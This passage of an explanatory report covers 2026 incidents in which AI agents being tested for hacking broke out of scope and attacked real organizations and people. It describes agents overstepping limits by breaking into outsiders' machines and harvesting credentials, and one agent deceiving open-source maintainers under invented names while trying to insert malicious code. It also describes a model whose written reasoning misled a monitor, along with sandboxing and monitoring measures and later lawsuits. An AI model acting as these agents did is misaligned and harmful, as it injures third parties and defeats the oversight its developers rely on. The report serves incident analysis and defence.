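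The fourth incident, in January 2026, was the earliest. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for giving up didn't work because of a configuration error. The model then broke into an outsider's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it used up its token budget.

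Anthropic's first search missed the records of the January run. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found no other cases as serious. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and further transcripts.

Each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching live would have had time to step in. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

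### Internet access on purpose

AISI had a similar incident in July, but it had deliberately connected its test agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. In 10 of 122 runs, AISI found that agents had acted against real people or organizations, or otherwise gone beyond the test. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

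In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, the agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of the exercise. It emailed the maintainers under invented names and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. A maintainer refused the code. Someone else, who was suspicious of the code, ran it in a sandbox, which briefly gave the agent access to that sandbox. AISI says it found no evidence of real-world harm, but it adds that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

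Agents in separate runs also found material that the others had left on GitHub, much as OpenAI's agents had done through a package proxy. OpenAI (2026) says GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

The unauthorized activity began on 25 July. AISI was not monitoring the test itself. It noticed the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

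The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not. But the agents were not "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", according to AISI's report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

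### Irregular's tests

Irregular, the security company that later tested GPT-6 Astra, built the test environments involved in all four of Anthropic's incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Three other developers have reported break-ins during Irregular's tests. AISI's case was separate because AISI ran its own test.

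| Developer | Break-ins during Irregular's tests | Made public in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents, in seven runs | 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | A website that shared the fictional company's name | 4 August |
| Meta | One company, by the model Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies, by Gemini | 18 September |

Meta confirmed that its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to a Reuters report carried by The News and based on unnamed sources, the model had also altered the company's internal systems. In a letter to Meta, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned its sandboxing, monitoring and how it approves tests with reduced safeguards.

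Google had known about its three cases since July but confirmed them only when The Wall Street Journal asked. It said they did not need to be disclosed because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognized a real company. Yet Gemini had entered protected systems by guessing passwords or using credentials it found online. Google's standard lets a developer keep such an intrusion from the public if the developer itself decides that no harm resulted.

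Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August. It traces the problem to a single scenario, in which the fictional company's name matched a real web domain that Irregular's staff had missed. Irregular says the public disclosures all concern the same underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". It adds that it had fixed the fault before 30 July and that the affected parties had been notified.

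The single-scenario explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each incident involved a different scenario and only one involved a shared name. Irregular also said it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented, but Google's confirmation came weeks later. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that an outsider could not check anything in the post.

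It is still unclear how the connection came to be open. Anthropic calls it both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular says realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers. The two companies may have assumed different things about the environment.

METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

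### Small risks over many runs

Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's first count was six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Developers run so many tests that even a much lower rate would probably produce an incident.

If each run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing an open internet connection, and the runs were independent, the chance that none of the 141,006 runs did so would be 0.99999^141,006, or about 24%. The chance of at least one incident would therefore be about 76%.

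If a second control, such as a monitor that ends a run when the model contacts an outside address, stopped 19 in 20 of these cases, the rate would fall to one in two million and the chance of at least one incident to about 7%. A fairly ordinary second control would therefore make a large difference, as long as it failed independently of the first.

A shared fault can remove this benefit. Suppose the people who set up the monitor also believe that the environment is offline, and tell it to treat every address as simulated. The monitor might still catch 19 in 20 cases of other misbehaviour, but it would miss every case caused by the open connection, so the chance of an incident would still be 76%.

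A control can also fail for a whole batch of runs at once. Suppose an operator sets a firewall rule once per batch of 141,006 runs and gets it right 19 times in 20. In a batch with the wrong rule, no run is protected, and the chance of an incident is 76% again. The average chance per batch is about 4%, which is lower than 7%, but over 20 batches the operator has a 64% chance of getting at least one rule wrong.

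The runs aren't independent either. Four of Anthropic's first six attacked the same company for the same reason, and one test company's mistakes affected four developers. AISI's rate was 1 run in 12, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's. Many of Anthropic's 141,006 runs may not have had a working connection, so the comparison is unfair, and an average from one setup can be a poor guide to another. An operator learns more by checking before each batch whether the test machines can reach the internet.

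### Anthropic's new rules and the evidence for them

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these rules:

- Run hacking tests in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, keep the API keys outside it, and verify this setup before every test. Exceptions that need internet access require separate arrangements with Anthropic.
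- Before testing begins, have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.
- Check that the task has a solution.
- State in every prompt what is in and out of scope, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a claim about the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves its scope.

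Telling a model not to use the internet has a practical advantage over telling it that there is no internet, because the instruction still applies if the network is open by mistake. The claim would then be false, and the model might conclude that whatever it finds is simulated.

Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally. It moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation and built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape or use unexpected internet access before they run. The classifier then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks to add a similar classifier, and some high-risk training environments were still on hold at the end of August.

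Anthropic searched recent internal tests of unreleased models on its own systems and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It found that models had used configuration mistakes, but none of these had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has published an independent check of whether outside evaluators now follow the rules.

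Anthropic has tested its monitoring more thoroughly, by applying several monitors to the records of the first three incidents:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier in Claude Code | Would have blocked 66% of actions | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | About 50% during the attack | Flagged the run, but only because the model had described the harm |

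The 1% is an example of a shared fault. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which persuaded the monitor, itself a Claude model. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic instructs evaluators to monitor a model's reasoning, which can reveal a plan early, but these results suggest they also need a monitor that never sees the reasoning.

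The filters in Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three incidents almost immediately because they block the hacking exercise itself, which also makes them useless in a hacking test. Anthropic says the new blocking classifier catches these behaviours "reliably", but it gives no figures. Like OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, this test used incidents that the developers already knew about when they built the monitor.

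The evidence that stating the scope helps is mixed. Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but 40% of the time if it had taken three steps since the reminder. The model was already well outside its task when it got the reminder, so an instruction at the start of a run might work better.

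Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't predict what would happen in ordinary tests. But they suggest that a written limit should not be the only control, even for newer models.

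The evidence for avoiding impossible tasks is stronger. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a permitted way to give up, the model abandoned the task within four turns of losing its target in every replay. So evaluators should also check that the command for giving up works, since it failed in the January incident.

### Operational failure or the models' own conduct

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model in a test, and alignment means a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that Claude attacked real companies because its prompt had led it to think they were simulated. Anthropic still believes that a sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents. It also found no sign that the models pursued goals of their own or hid what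 they did.

The operational failure doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that the company was real. Clearer limits would probably have helped. In replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the company's site 69% of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

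Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. When other copies of the model looked at the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, but during the run itself the model clearly labelled only about 1% that way. Researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding strong hints that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the internet was real rose from 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of them, the same as without the hints. It gave up its route to PyPI only when told plainly that it was dealing with a live host on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

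Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It is still uncertain whether Mythos 5 sincerely thought it was in a simulation. Tools that examine the model's internal activity found weak signs of unspoken doubt, but these tools can produce false explanations. For security, this uncertainty matters less than the replays, which show that the model usually didn't change course when the evidence changed.

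The AISI case also weakens the July explanation. AISI meant its agents to use the internet, so a false claim that they were offline is unlikely to explain why Mythos 5 deceived real people there. AISI is still unsure when, or how fully, the agent understood that those people were real.

In July, Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that the research model stopped on its own. But when researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

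Anthropic's training decisions probably contributed to the models' conduct. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks where the right response was to accept that something was blocked. Staff found the other version more usable, and Anthropic chose it despite its slightly worse alignment results. Anthropic now says leaving out those exercises was a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 behave worse.

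The July explanation gave too little weight to the models' conduct, which determined how far the attacks went once the open connection had made them possible. Closing the connection should still come first, because an operator can check a network rule before a test starts, and can do so more reliably than anyone can yet check a model's judgement.

### The legal aftermath

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit also accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which California law defines as a harm to a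 whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that Bonta's figure of 80 known incidents comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during testing, and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. A court could count the violations differently, but 80 would cost each defendant only $200,000, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has produced since July. No court has yet ruled on the claims.
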